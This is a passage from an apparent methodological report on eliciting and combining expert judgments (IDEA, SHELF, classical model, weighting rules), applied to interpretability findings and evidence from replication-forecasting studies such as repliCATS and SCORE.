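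Performance weights can make this problem worse. Soares and colleagues warn that such weights may give the most influence to experts who are well informed but biased. For example, a Goodfire researcher might predict ablation results in GPT-2 very accurately and still overrate Goodfire's own work on neurons. An organiser could check for this bias by including seed questions about each expert's own method and about rival methods. Estimates that average ten points too high for an expert's own method and ten points too low for rival methods suggest partiality, although a handful of seed questions can't prove it.

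Staff at a company like Goodfire may also avoid giving a low probability if their managers might see it. *EXPLICIT*, a study of remote elicitation in health care, mentions that some experts who know little about the topic display high confidence to protect their public image, and that others give answers meant to influence the decision.

A panel drawn from one school of thought has a different weakness, because its members may all make the same mistake. If n experts' errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of r, their average is worth as much as that of

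n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, ten experts are worth 3.6 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.67, they are worth only 1.4. Williams and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis in which 93% of the elicitation studies examined had correlations of 0.67 or higher between experts. Ten people who trained in the same lab may therefore tell an organiser little more than one or two of them would.

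### Why reputation is a poor guide

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether an organiser could find good assessors by asking experts whom they trust. The study ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would do, then answered five to ten factual questions. They largely agreed on who would do well. The correlation between self-ratings and colleagues' ratings was between 0.68 and 0.94, even in workshops where most participants had only just met.

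These ratings hardly predicted who would be accurate, and none of their correlations with accuracy was statistically significant. The average correlation across the six workshops, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.18 in favour of the more highly rated people, which would explain only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The workshops asked too few questions to measure accuracy precisely, so the true link could be somewhat stronger.

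In the reef study, peers had not recommended the most accurate and best-calibrated participants. Peers had named 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet the median man's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the median woman. The women gave slightly wider ranges, and this is only one study, but the result is a reason not to rely on nominations alone.

Weighting experts by citation counts doesn't seem to be any better. Colson and Cooke describe a study in which citation-based weights could leave the panel's combined judgments very poorly calibrated. In interpretability, such weights would probably favour people who worked on sparse autoencoders during the excitement of 2023, whether or not their predictions came true.

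### Four ways to run an elicitation

In the Delphi method, experts answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds and with no other contact. The classic version continues until a required share of them agree, which organisers have set anywhere from 51% to 80%. A version from the European Food Safety Authority uses a fixed number of rounds and then combines the final distributions mathematically. In one study that used it, three melanoma specialists saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons before a second round, and the analysts averaged the results.

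SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, is designed to produce a single distribution that the whole group can accept. A facilitator first trains the experts in probability with a practice problem and asks about their interests and evidence. Each expert then privately gives a minimum and maximum, then a median and quartiles. The group sees everyone's distributions and discusses them. Because full agreement is often impossible, the facilitator asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion and seeing all the evidence. Experts can accept that distribution without giving up their own opinions.

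In the classical model, experts answer separately, traditionally in private interviews with an analyst. They may meet beforehand to discuss the task, but they don't negotiate over answers. The model then gives overconfident experts less weight, but this doesn't reduce their overconfidence.

In the IDEA protocol, experts investigate the questions and answer them alone, then see each other's anonymous answers and discuss the differences without having to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically. In the reef study, the facilitator asked people with especially high or low estimates to explain their reasoning. The process took about five weeks by email and needed little more than a conference call and PDF forms.

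IDEA's standard format asks four questions about each quantity:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest it could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

To compare the answers, the analyst rescales every range to the same confidence level. The new lower bound is

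best estimate − (best estimate − lowest) × target confidence ÷ stated confidence

and the upper bound works the same way. Suppose an expert is asked what percentage of a behaviour a circuit explains and answers 20, 80 and 50, with 60% confidence. The 90% range then runs from 50 − 30 × 90 ÷ 60 = 5 to 95. If that looks too wide, the expert can change it in the second round.

This crude rescaling can make experts look a little more overconfident than they are. If an expert's uncertainty follows a normal distribution and the original range really had a 60% chance of containing the truth, the stretched range has about a 79% chance, not 90%. This effect is far too small to explain the 36% in the aircraft study.

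The fourth question, which asks experts how confident they are in their range, does seem to reduce overconfidence. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tried the format with 79 specialists in public health and ecology, whose 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. Two of their three studies compared formats, and in those, experts were less overconfident when they could state their own confidence than when they had to produce a range for a fixed confidence level.

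For yes/no findings, experts can give a lowest, highest and best probability, as *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes for published claims in social science. Only the best estimate can be scored, because we can observe whether a finding is true but not a "true probability" to compare with the range. The range is still useful in discussion. An expert who says 50% with a range of 45% to 55% probably thinks the evidence is balanced, while one who gives a range of 10% to 90% may just not know the literature.

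Few experiments have compared these procedures directly, so much of the following table is based on how they work rather than on measured effects:

| Bias | Delphi | SHELF | Classical model | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Asks for bounds first, but the group's summary can become an anchor | Asks for bounds first | Gives less weight to experts whose ranges are too narrow | Asks for bounds first and lets experts state their confidence |
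| Availability | Other people's written reasons may add forgotten cases | Discussion and shared evidence add cases | Relies on what the expert and interviewer remember | Discussion adds cases |
| Neglect of base rates | Little effect unless the organiser raises them | Training can cover them | Seeds may expose the error | Discussion helps if someone raises them |
| Confirmation bias | Experts can read opposing reasons | Opponents can object, and the impartial observer encourages distance | The interviewer has to supply the objections | Opponents can object |
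| Group pressure | Anonymity hides status, but people still see the majority view | Strongest, because the group has to settle on one distribution | None during the interview | Possible in discussion, but final answers are private |
| Motives | Little effect | Experts declare interests and imagine an impartial observer | Seeds may not reveal them | Opponents can challenge a biased answer but not change it |

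Discussion carries the most risk when the group has to agree. Soares and colleagues warn that a consensus can hide real disagreement and make the final distribution too narrow. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the SHELF distributions for the seed questions tended to be narrower than the mathematical combinations, but they also scored best on two of three measures. The extra confidence may therefore have been justified, though the panel had only three members, who had already answered the same questions alone. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, found that discussion made experts less certain.

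### What training, feedback and a second estimate achieve

Short training modestly improves people's probability judgments. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that in a large forecasting tournament about world politics, less than an hour of training in probability improved Brier scores by 6–11% relative to no training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people detailed feedback on their calibration after each session of 200 general-knowledge questions. Nearly all the improvement came after the first session, and it carried over only partly to other tasks.

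Experience helps most when feedback is quick and clear. Burgman and colleagues point to weather forecasters, who find out within days whether they were right. Interpretability researchers get similar feedback on whether an ablation lowers a model's accuracy, but almost never on whether an explanation is correct. An organiser could start with ten practice questions about ablations and reveal each answer immediately. This would probably make experts' ranges for similar quantities more realistic, but it might not improve their credences about explanations.

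Estimates usually improve after discussion. In the reef study, 44 people changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of them became more accurate overall. Of the 45 who changed their ranges, 25 became better calibrated, 12 stayed the same and eight became worse. The median group's 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time after discussion, up from 69%. In the aircraft study, eight of the nine experts improved, and their 90% ranges typically contained two or three more of the 14 true values than before, but six experts still had calibration scores below 0.05.

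It isn't clear how much of this benefit came from the discussion. The reef study had no control group of people who reconsidered their estimates without discussion, and the aircraft team had reworded some confusing questions between rounds. In two of the six workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, half the participants saw other people's estimates but didn't discuss them. Average accuracy rose in all six workshops, and excluding the participants who had no discussion made no important difference to the results. Seeing the range of opinion may therefore account for some of the benefit.

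Discussion most clearly helps by catching blunders. One reef participant estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey, apparently by confusing the count with the percentage of coral cover. After seeing the group's answers, this person changed the estimate to 0.6, and the true figure was 0.14. An expert could similarly confuse neurons with neuron poles, and a colleague would probably notice the mistake faster than a statistician.

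Reef participants showed few signs of giving in to the group. The median participant who stayed for the second round changed only three of 13 best estimates, so people seem to have been influenced more by their own first answers than by anyone else's. But most of them were emailing strangers about topics such as starfish and water temperature. Interpretability researchers who know each other, and whose careers depend on the answers, might behave differently.

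### Choosing and running a panel

For interpretability findings, IDEA seems the best starting point. Experts in this field often disagree because they read a claim differently. Private interviews may not reveal this, and a forced consensus would hide the disagreements that readers most need to see. An organiser can still add seed questions and weight experts by their performance on them where the seeds resemble the target questions.

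A panel can be small. In the reef study, groups of five to nine did about as well as all 58 remaining participants combined. About a quarter of the original participants had dropped out by the second round, and Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting ten to twelve people to allow for dropouts.

A panel's mix of people matters more than its size. For a finding about neurons, a panel of twelve might include three people who work mainly on neurons, three on sparse autoencoders, two on probes and two on circuits, plus two from outside the field, such as a statistician and a neuroscientist. No more than two members should share an employer. The organiser should publish how many people declined. In the aircraft study, only 23 of the 113 people invited accepted, and an invitation to judge a controversial claim will probably attract those with the strongest opinions.

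Researchers who produced a finding should present their evidence and answer questions, but their probabilities shouldn't count towards the result. The same applies to anyone whose pay depends directly on the answer. Excluding everyone with any interest would leave almost nobody, so the remaining experts should declare their interests before they see the questions. They should list their employers and shares, papers on the method or its rivals, pending grant applications, and public predictions. Public predictions are easy to forget, but someone who has said online that sparse autoencoders have failed would be embarrassed to give them a 70% chance of success.

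The organiser can then recalculate the panel's answer without the people who declared the strongest interests, and publish both answers if they differ much. The aircraft team ran a similar check by adding back the eleven people it had excluded for knowing some seed answers. This hardly changed the equal-weight average on the target questions.

Experts should answer under code names, as they did in the reef study. The organiser keeps the real names so that independent reviewers can check the work, but employers and other panel members never see who gave which number. In a field this small, people may recognise each other's writing or favourite examples, so the facilitator should paraphrase comments before passing them on.

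A live meeting would end the experts' anonymity. The facilitators of the aircraft workshops felt that discussion was fuller face to face than by email, but they found strong personalities harder to manage in person. For interpretability, the safest compromise is probably for each expert to answer the seed questions on a private video call and for the panel to discuss in writing.

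## Does weighting by calibration beat a simple average?

The simplest way to combine the experts' answers is to average them. The classical model instead gives more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions. Its supporters have compared the two rules on dozens of real panels, and performance weighting usually does better, mainly because it gives narrower distributions. But those distributions tend to be somewhat less well calibrated than the ones from simple averaging, and the weights are unstable with only ten or twenty seed questions.

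### Scoring a panel on its own seeds

An analyst can score a panel's combined distribution on the seed questions in the same way as an individual expert's. Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on this test, though the published counts differ. Colson and Cooke reported 32 wins in 33 studies in 2017, but 31 wins in the same 33 in their 2018 review. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) gives a total of 76 wins in 78.

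The difference between 32 and 31 comes from one study of chronic wasting disease, an infection of deer. Performance weights narrowly beat equal weights there when each expert had a single weight for all questions, but narrowly lost, by roughly 0.049 to 0.054, when the weights varied by question. The 2017 paper counts a loss only where equal weights beat both versions, while the 2018 review considers only the weights that vary by question. The total of 78 includes the 45 older studies in Cooke and Goossens's database.

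All three counts exaggerate the advantage, because the weights and the panel's score come from the same seed questions. An expert who was lucky on those questions gets more weight, and the same luck then raises the panel's score.

### Clemen's objection and Cooke's reply

In 2008 Clemen tested performance weights on questions that hadn't been used to set them. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat the simple average in nine of 14 studies, and chance would produce at least nine wins about 21% of the time. According to Williams and colleagues, Clemen found that performance weights gave more informative but less well calibrated distributions. Lin and Cheng later published two studies. The first found a clear advantage for performance weights across 28 panels, and the second found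 none across 40. Their figures are hard to rely on, however. Cooke compared the first study with the published data and couldn't identify six of the 28 panels.

Cooke's main reply is that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If each expert is weighted by the probability they gave these results, the two get equal weight and the panel's forecast for heads is 50%. But if the analyst removes one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the panel does badly on every removed toss.

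The bias is real, but the example also supports Clemen's worry, because a single toss changed the weights from equal to four-to-one.

### Training sets and test sets

Colson and Cooke held back a fifth of the seeds instead of a single seed. With ten seeds, the analyst calculates the weights from eight (the training set) and scores both rules on the other two (the test set). The analyst repeats this for all 45 ways to choose the eight, averages each rule's scores, and divides the performance-weight average by the equal-weight average. A ratio above 1 means performance weights scored better.

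Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score was 1.44, compared with 3.36 when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. The gain came entirely from informativeness. The performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about three quarters as high.

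Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies, including the original 33. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them, with a typical ratio of 1.63. The average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights.

These ratios probably overstate the benefit of performance weights, because two questions can't measure calibration well, which favors the narrower distribution. In a study of children's health insurance in Nebraska, performance weights gave everything to one expert with a calibration score of 0.03. On all ten seed questions, they scored 0.05, against 0.26 for equal weights. Yet performance weights won on test sets of two questions, with a ratio of 1.73, and lost on test sets of five, with a ratio of 0.69.

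When the seeds were split in half, performance weights beat the simple average in 22 of the 33 studies, with a typical ratio of 1.28. Weights based on half the seeds are less reliable, so the true advantage may lie between 1.28 and 1.44.

### Are the forecasts closer to the truth?

Many readers will look only at the panel's median, which the classical model isn't designed to make accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi nevertheless report that performance weights improved predictions by 58%, meaning that the simple average's error was 58% larger than the performance-weighted panel's. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by about 37%.

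Even 37% overstates the benefit of performance weights, because the comparison was with the average of the experts' medians, which is a weak form of equal weighting. Performance weights reduced the error by about 18% compared with averaging the experts' whole distributions and taking the median of the result. The paper mentions no separate test set for this comparison, so the gain on new questions is probably smaller.

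Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) provide better evidence because they used separate test sets. Colson and Cooke report that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of the 75 million predictions in Eggstaff and colleagues' study. These predictions are far from independent because they reuse the seeds of 62 studies in different combinations, but the result suggests that performance weights help with point estimates too.

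### Unstable weights

The 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 seeds, eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight each received all the weight for some sets and none for others. Cooke and colleagues concede that their tests support the method in general and not the particular weights that a study ends up with, but an organiser with a single panel has to use those weights.

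They used a shuffling test to answer the charge that the weights reflect luck. For each study, they created 1,000 artificial panels by randomly exchanging the experts' answers to each question. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of shuffled scores in two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20.

So experts do differ in skill, but an organiser can accept that and still doubt that ten seed questions will show who is better. Cooke and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that equal weights rest on a false assumption. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Differences within real panels are often much larger than that, so ten seed questions can usually identify the worst experts, but they are much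 less reliable for choosing between the best two.

### Relying on one or two experts

Colson and Cooke report that with one weight per expert, a single person got all the weight in 15 of the 33 studies. They say the other experts may also have done well, but that including their answers would have diluted the best expert's. The test results give this some support. Across the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.0 where one expert had all the weight and 1.4 elsewhere. It was also much higher where the best expert was very well calibrated, so relying on one person seems to work when that person is outstanding.

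The formula can also give almost all the weight to one expert when the whole panel is poorly calibrated. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, yet one of them received 98.2% of the weight. Equal weights offer some protection because experts' errors partly cancel. Although most experts in the 33 studies were poorly calibrated, the equal-weighted panel's calibration score never fell below 0.04.

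### The analyst's time

Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to their earlier study of the Great Barrier Reef. They had struggled to find questions about the reef that would have answers within three to six months, even though scientists monitor it closely. They also found the Excalibur software difficult and slow to use.

Cooke and colleagues accept that the method takes time, but argue that most of it goes into writing clear questions, which any good elicitation needs. They think it is harder to find an analyst who knows enough statistics to run the method and explain it. Plenty of people in interpretability know the mathematics, so the main work would be creating and checking the seed questions.

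The reef study suggests how much a small interpretability panel might gain from weighting, since its eight groups were of similar size, with about seven experts each. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights, 0.50 with one optimised weight per expert and 0.60 with optimised weights that varied by question. The median calibration score was 0.36 for all three, so the gain again came from narrower distributions. In some groups, optimised weights also made the group's best estimates less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues tested the weights only on the questions used to set them, and they warn that performance weights won't always help.

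### Weights without an optimised cut-off

Much of the instability comes from choosing the cut-off that gives the panel its best score on the seed questions. With so few questions, a cut-off can easily score best by luck.

In 2026 Calleo simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 seeds and then 40 new questions. In one type of panel, half the experts were biased or overconfident. In the other, six were well calibrated and two had mild faults. Calleo measured the error on the new questions with a standard penalty for quantiles that lie far from the true value, and divided it by the error of equal weights:

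| Rule | Error relative to equal weights | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Performance weights, optimised cut-off | About 0.94 to 1.01 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Performance weights, no cut-off | 0.81 to 0.87 | About 3 to 5 |

Performance weights reduced the error by 13% to 19% without a cut-off. With an optimised cut-off, they gained little and in some cases did slightly worse than equal weights, even when the seeds were independent.

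The simulation is close in size to an interpretability panel, but its experts were mathematical constructions, and its new questions were of the same kind as the seeds. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on real panels. Colson and Cooke used separate test sets only for optimised weights. Optimisation considerably improved the scores on the seeds themselves, as it is bound to do.

Cooke's proof that the score rewards honesty requires a cut-off, but a very low one, fixed in advance, would meet that requirement and hardly change the weights.

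### Averaging quantiles or distributions

Equal weighting can mean two things. Suppose two experts estimate what percentage of a behaviour a circuit accounts for. One gives 10, 15 and 20 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and the other gives 70, 75 and 80.

If the analyst averages the quantiles, the panel's answer is 40%, 45% and 50%. This makes the panel seem 90% sure that the figure lies between 40% and 50%, where neither expert expects it to be. It also makes the panel seem as confident as each expert, although the two completely disagree.

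If the analyst averages the distributions, each expert contributes half of the panel's probability. Most of it lies near 15 or near 75, with very little in between, and the 90% range runs from about 10 to about 80. The median still falls in the gap, near 47, so the organiser should publish the whole distribution, not only the median and the ends of the 90% range.

The evidence mostly favours averaging distributions over averaging quantiles, though some researchers prefer quantiles because averaged distributions can be very wide. In the 33 studies, averaging quantiles gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 cases, and Colson and Cooke found that averaging distributions had the better combined score in 23. In the reef study, the median group's combined score was 0.14 for averaged quantiles and 0.41 for averaged distributions. The IDEA protocol commonly averages quantiles, so an organiser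 who uses it for interpretability should average distributions instead.

### Combining yes/no credences

Suppose five experts give a finding credences of 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 1%. The usual rules give quite different answers:

| Rule | Panel's credence | Brier score if true | Brier score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62% | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Median | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Average of log-odds | 52% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
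| Weights based on Brier scores | 67% | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The mean has a useful guarantee. For any claim,

(mean credence − outcome)² = average of the experts' squared errors − variance of their credences

The panel's Brier score is therefore never worse than the average of the experts' scores, and the improvement grows as the experts disagree more. A single expert may still score better than the panel.

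The median ignores how extreme an outlier is, which helps if someone has misread the question. But it can jump in a field with rival schools. If seven members of a panel of twelve say 80% and five say 20%, the median is 80%. If two of the seven switch to 20%, the median falls to 20%, while the mean falls only from 55% to 45%.

Log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Averaging them gives strong opinions much more influence, so the expert who said 1% pulls the panel down to 52%. This is reasonable if that expert has found a fatal flaw that the others missed, but harmful if the expert is overconfident. An answer of 0% would force the panel to 0% whatever the others said, so an organiser using this rule should limit answers to between 1% and 99%.

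For the last row, the four experts who agree have Brier scores of 0.20 on earlier claims, the fifth has 0.30, and each expert's weight is proportional to one divided by their score. Even this sizeable difference in scores moves the panel's probability only four percentage points from the mean. The difference could also be luck. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives 80% to each of fifteen claims has an expected Brier score of 0.16, but chance typically moves the score about 0.06 in either direction. Hemming and colleagues note that nobody has turned the Brier score into a formal weighting scheme.

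The rules differ only slightly on real data. *Introducing {aggreCAT}* (Wilkinson and Gould, 2026), a guide to software for combining expert judgments, compares four rules on 25 experts' credences about 25 published claims. The Brier score was 0.152 for the mean and 0.148 for weights based on a quiz. Weights based on the width of each expert's range did best, with 0.137, and weights based on how many reasons each expert gave did worst, with 0.154. Each rule put 21 claims on the correct side of 50%. With so few claims, these differences are weak evidence about which rule is best, and many of the experts probably knew some of the answers already. The comparison didn't include log-odds or Brier weights. For the ten claims whose medians Wilkinson and Gould list, the median was within eight percentage points of the mean.

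### A rule for an interpretability panel

For 8 to 15 researchers with 10 to 20 seed questions, the organiser should fix equal weights as the main rule, averaging the experts' whole distributions for quantities and their credences for yes/no claims. Performance weights mainly help by making the combined distribution narrower, but readers of a disputed finding first need a well-calibrated probability. Equal weights also avoid the untested assumption that skill on the seed questions carries over to disputed findings, and they prevent any single researcher from determining the result.

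For quantities that resemble the seeds, the organiser should also report the answer with performance weights and no optimised cut-off. That rule did best in Calleo's simulation, and the case for it is stronger with 20 seeds about several models than with ten about one model. If no expert's calibration score reaches 0.01, it would be better to omit this second figure, because the weights would mostly reflect who was least badly calibrated. For yes/no claims, the median is the more useful second figure, because a large gap between it and the mean shows that the panel is split or that a few people gave extreme probabilities.

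The organiser should publish these choices before anyone answers, because an analyst who can try six rules afterwards can pick the most convenient result. The results can differ widely. With performance weights, the invented experts A, B and C gave a 57% chance that a disputed circuit accounts for more than 60% of a behaviour. With equal weights, and an answer of 40, 50 and 60 from B, they would give 42%. Readers should see both numbers, and the facilitator should ask C, who gave by far the highest estimate, what the others may have missed.

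Once the answers to the target questions are known, the organiser can score both rules on them. This has rarely been possible elsewhere. Colson and Cooke report that analysts later obtained such answers in only two of the 45 older studies. Interpretability researchers can rerun many of their experiments, so they could find out within a few panels whether performance weights should be the main rule.

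## How well have experts predicted which published findings hold up?

No rule for combining experts' answers will help much if the experts can't tell sound findings from unsound ones. Interpretability researchers have hardly been tested on this, so the closest evidence comes from tests of social scientists. In these tests, forecasters give the probability that a published claim will replicate, meaning that it will hold when other teams repeat the study with new data. A replication usually counts as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The forecasters' accuracy has ranged from excellent to no better than chance.

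### The repliCATS pilot

The repliCATS project asks small groups to judge published claims using the IDEA protocol. In 2019 it tried the method on 25 claims from earlier replication projects, with five groups of five people at a psychology conference. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) reports a classification accuracy of 84%, meaning the combined probability was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims.

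They also report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94. If we pick at random one claim that replicated and one that didn't, the AUC is the chance that the forecasters gave the higher probability to the one that replicated. Guessing gives 0.5.

Both figures probably overstate how well the method works. With only 25 claims, an accuracy of 84% is compatible with a long-run accuracy of about 65% to 94%. The replication results were already public, and Fraser and colleagues expected some participants to know them. Most participants were also psychologists judging psychology papers, which is easier than judging an unfamiliar field.

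Earlier projects used surveys or prediction markets. In a replication market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar only if a study replicates, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance of replication. The accuracy of these methods ranged from 61%, for 18 economics experiments, to 86%, for 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*.

### A harder test on COVID-19 preprints

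*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) tested the same procedure on claims with no known answers. The 100 claims came from preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from the first months of the pandemic. One set of groups was made up of 98 experienced participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, and the other of 88 undergraduates. A separate team ran a market and a survey on the same claims.

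Researchers then completed 35 replications. Of the 29 with enough statistical power to have a good chance of detecting a real effect, 19 succeeded.

| Method | Correct side of 50% | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced groups, after discussion | 64% | 0.25 |
| Undergraduate groups, after discussion | 66% | 0.18 |
| Opening market price, set from the original p-value | 76% | 0.47 |
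| Final market price | 69% | 0.41 |
| Average survey answer | 72% | 0.49 |
| Survey answers of the five top-ranked forecasters | 76% | 0.41 |
| "Yes" to every claim | 66% | None |

Neither kind of group did better than someone who said "yes" every time. The final market price got one more claim right than that rule, but two fewer than the opening price, which was based only on the p-value in the original paper. The two-claim difference may be luck, but there is no sign that two weeks of argument or trading would have added much to the p-value already in the preprint.

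The study's other measure of accuracy is one minus the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Experienced participants averaged 0.57 and undergraduates 0.58, and the study describes both as better than chance. But someone who gave every claim 65% would have scored 0.55. The measure rewards exaggeration because it doesn't square the gap. Someone who gave every claim 100% would have scored 0.66.

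The groups predicted the overall replication rate well but had little idea which claims would replicate. Experienced participants expected 65% of the claims to replicate and undergraduates expected 69%, while the actual rate was 66%.

Neither experience nor scores on a quiz about statistics and research methods made a clear difference to accuracy. The correlation between quiz scores and accuracy after discussion was −0.01. This is discouraging for weighting experts by quiz score, but the average participant had judged only about three of the replicated claims, far too few to measure one person's accuracy. Even the experienced participants weren't specialists in the topics, which included humour during the Italian lockdown, whereas a panel of interpretability researchers would know its subject better.

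Some of the poor performance may also have arisen because participants had to predict replications with newly collected data, while 13 of the 29 replications used existing datasets. Experienced groups correctly predicted 72% of the replications with new data but only 54% of the others. Undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, at 63% and 69%, so this explanation is far from certain.

Across four earlier projects with 103 findings, prediction markets were right about whether a finding would hold up 73% of the time. In another earlier study, of 22 tests of whether established theories would apply in a new context, both markets and surveys were right only half the time. Predicting whether a finding about Claude also holds for Gemini seems closer to the second task.

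### The SCORE programme

The largest test so far is SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2019 to find quicker ways of judging whether research is credible. It sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018. repliCATS groups judged 3,000 claims in 18 months, averaging less than half an hour per claim in workshops. A second team, Replication Markets, ran surveys and markets.

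*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims from 164 papers replicated (55%). The rate is 49% when each paper counts once, regardless of how many claims it contributed, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compared the forecasts with 37 independent, high-powered replications:

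| Team | AUC, median and range | Classification accuracy, median and range |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

These scores are respectable but well below the pilot's. The gap between 73% and 68% is about two claims, which is too small to favor markets over discussion groups. With only 37 claims, the true value behind an AUC of 0.76 could easily be 0.6 or 0.9. The New York Times (2026) reports a similar accuracy, about three quarters, for 132 replications.

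The ranges probably reflect different ways of combining the answers, since repliCATS calculated its group scores with 38 methods. The Center for Open Science quotes accuracies of 76% and 78%, the top of each range. An organiser who has to choose a method before the outcomes are known should expect an accuracy nearer the median.

In a third, less encouraging comparison, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports a median correlation of only 0.23 between replication outcomes and the SCORE programme's human and machine predictions, with a range from −0.10 to 0.47. The machine predictions probably lowered that median. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) reports that SCORE's three automated systems failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

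### Were the probabilities calibrated?

AUC and classification accuracy don't measure calibration. A panel that gave 51% to every claim that replicated and 49% to every claim that failed would get a perfect score on both, although its probabilities would be far too cautious. SCORE's main figures therefore show only that people could partly distinguish claims that replicated from claims that failed.

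Other studies at least compare the average forecast with the overall replication rate. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, gave each participant $50 to trade on replications of classic psychology experiments. The average forecast was 70% in the market and 65% in the survey, but only 57% of the experiments replicated. In pooled results from earlier projects, the average forecast was also too high, by 14 percentage points in markets and 12 in surveys.

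The COVID-19 forecasters had no such bias, but the average forecast in both studies was between 60% and 70%. People may expect about two thirds of published findings to hold up, whatever the field, and the preprints happened to match that expectation.

Interpretability researchers may have a similar default, and nobody has measured what share of their findings hold up.

### A contest for automated forecasts

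The Predicting Replicability Challenge, which the Center for Open Science launched in 2025, shows what can happen when that share changes. Teams built automated systems that estimated each claim's probability of replicating, and the organisers compared the systems' Brier scores with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate in the top fifth of forecasts | In the bottom fifth |
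|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 61% | 29% |

The count of successful teams uses each team's best entry, picked once the outcomes were known, so it is generous.

In the first round, about half the claims replicated whether the systems gave them 20% or 80%, so the probabilities contained almost no information. For the second round, teams could train their systems on the first round's outcomes, and the probabilities became better calibrated and better at distinguishing claims that replicated from those that didn't. In the third round, the systems still distinguished them fairly well, but the claims with the highest probabilities replicated much less often than predicted.

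The Center for Open Science suggests that the lower base rate of replication may be partly to blame. Suppose a system has correctly learned to give 80% to a certain kind of claim when 55% of all claims replicate. Those are odds of 4 to 1. If the base rate falls to 46% and the evidence is just as strong, the odds should fall too:

4 × (0.46 ÷ 0.54) ÷ (0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 2.8, or a probability of 74%

A system that still says 80% is now overconfident, although it reads the evidence as well as before.

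The change in base rate can't fully explain the poor scores, though. If an otherwise calibrated system gives every claim a probability nine percentage points too high, its Brier score rises by 0.09², or about 0.008. That could raise a score of 0.245 above 0.25, but it can't explain why some teams did much worse. The claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour, and systems trained on the earlier rounds may have relied on clues that were less informative there. With only 41 claims, the fall from 55% to 46% amounts to about four fewer successful replications.

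The organisers want Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before they would consider automated forecasts a workable way to assess research.

### Predictions about machine-learning experiments

Psychology papers and neural networks are very different subjects, so it would help to know how well machine-learning researchers predict results in their own field. The best test is by Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They showed 25 researchers in natural language processing 45 pairs of methods, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked them to predict which method in each pair would win on more benchmarks. Five people with a relevant background judged each pair, each taking about nine minutes.

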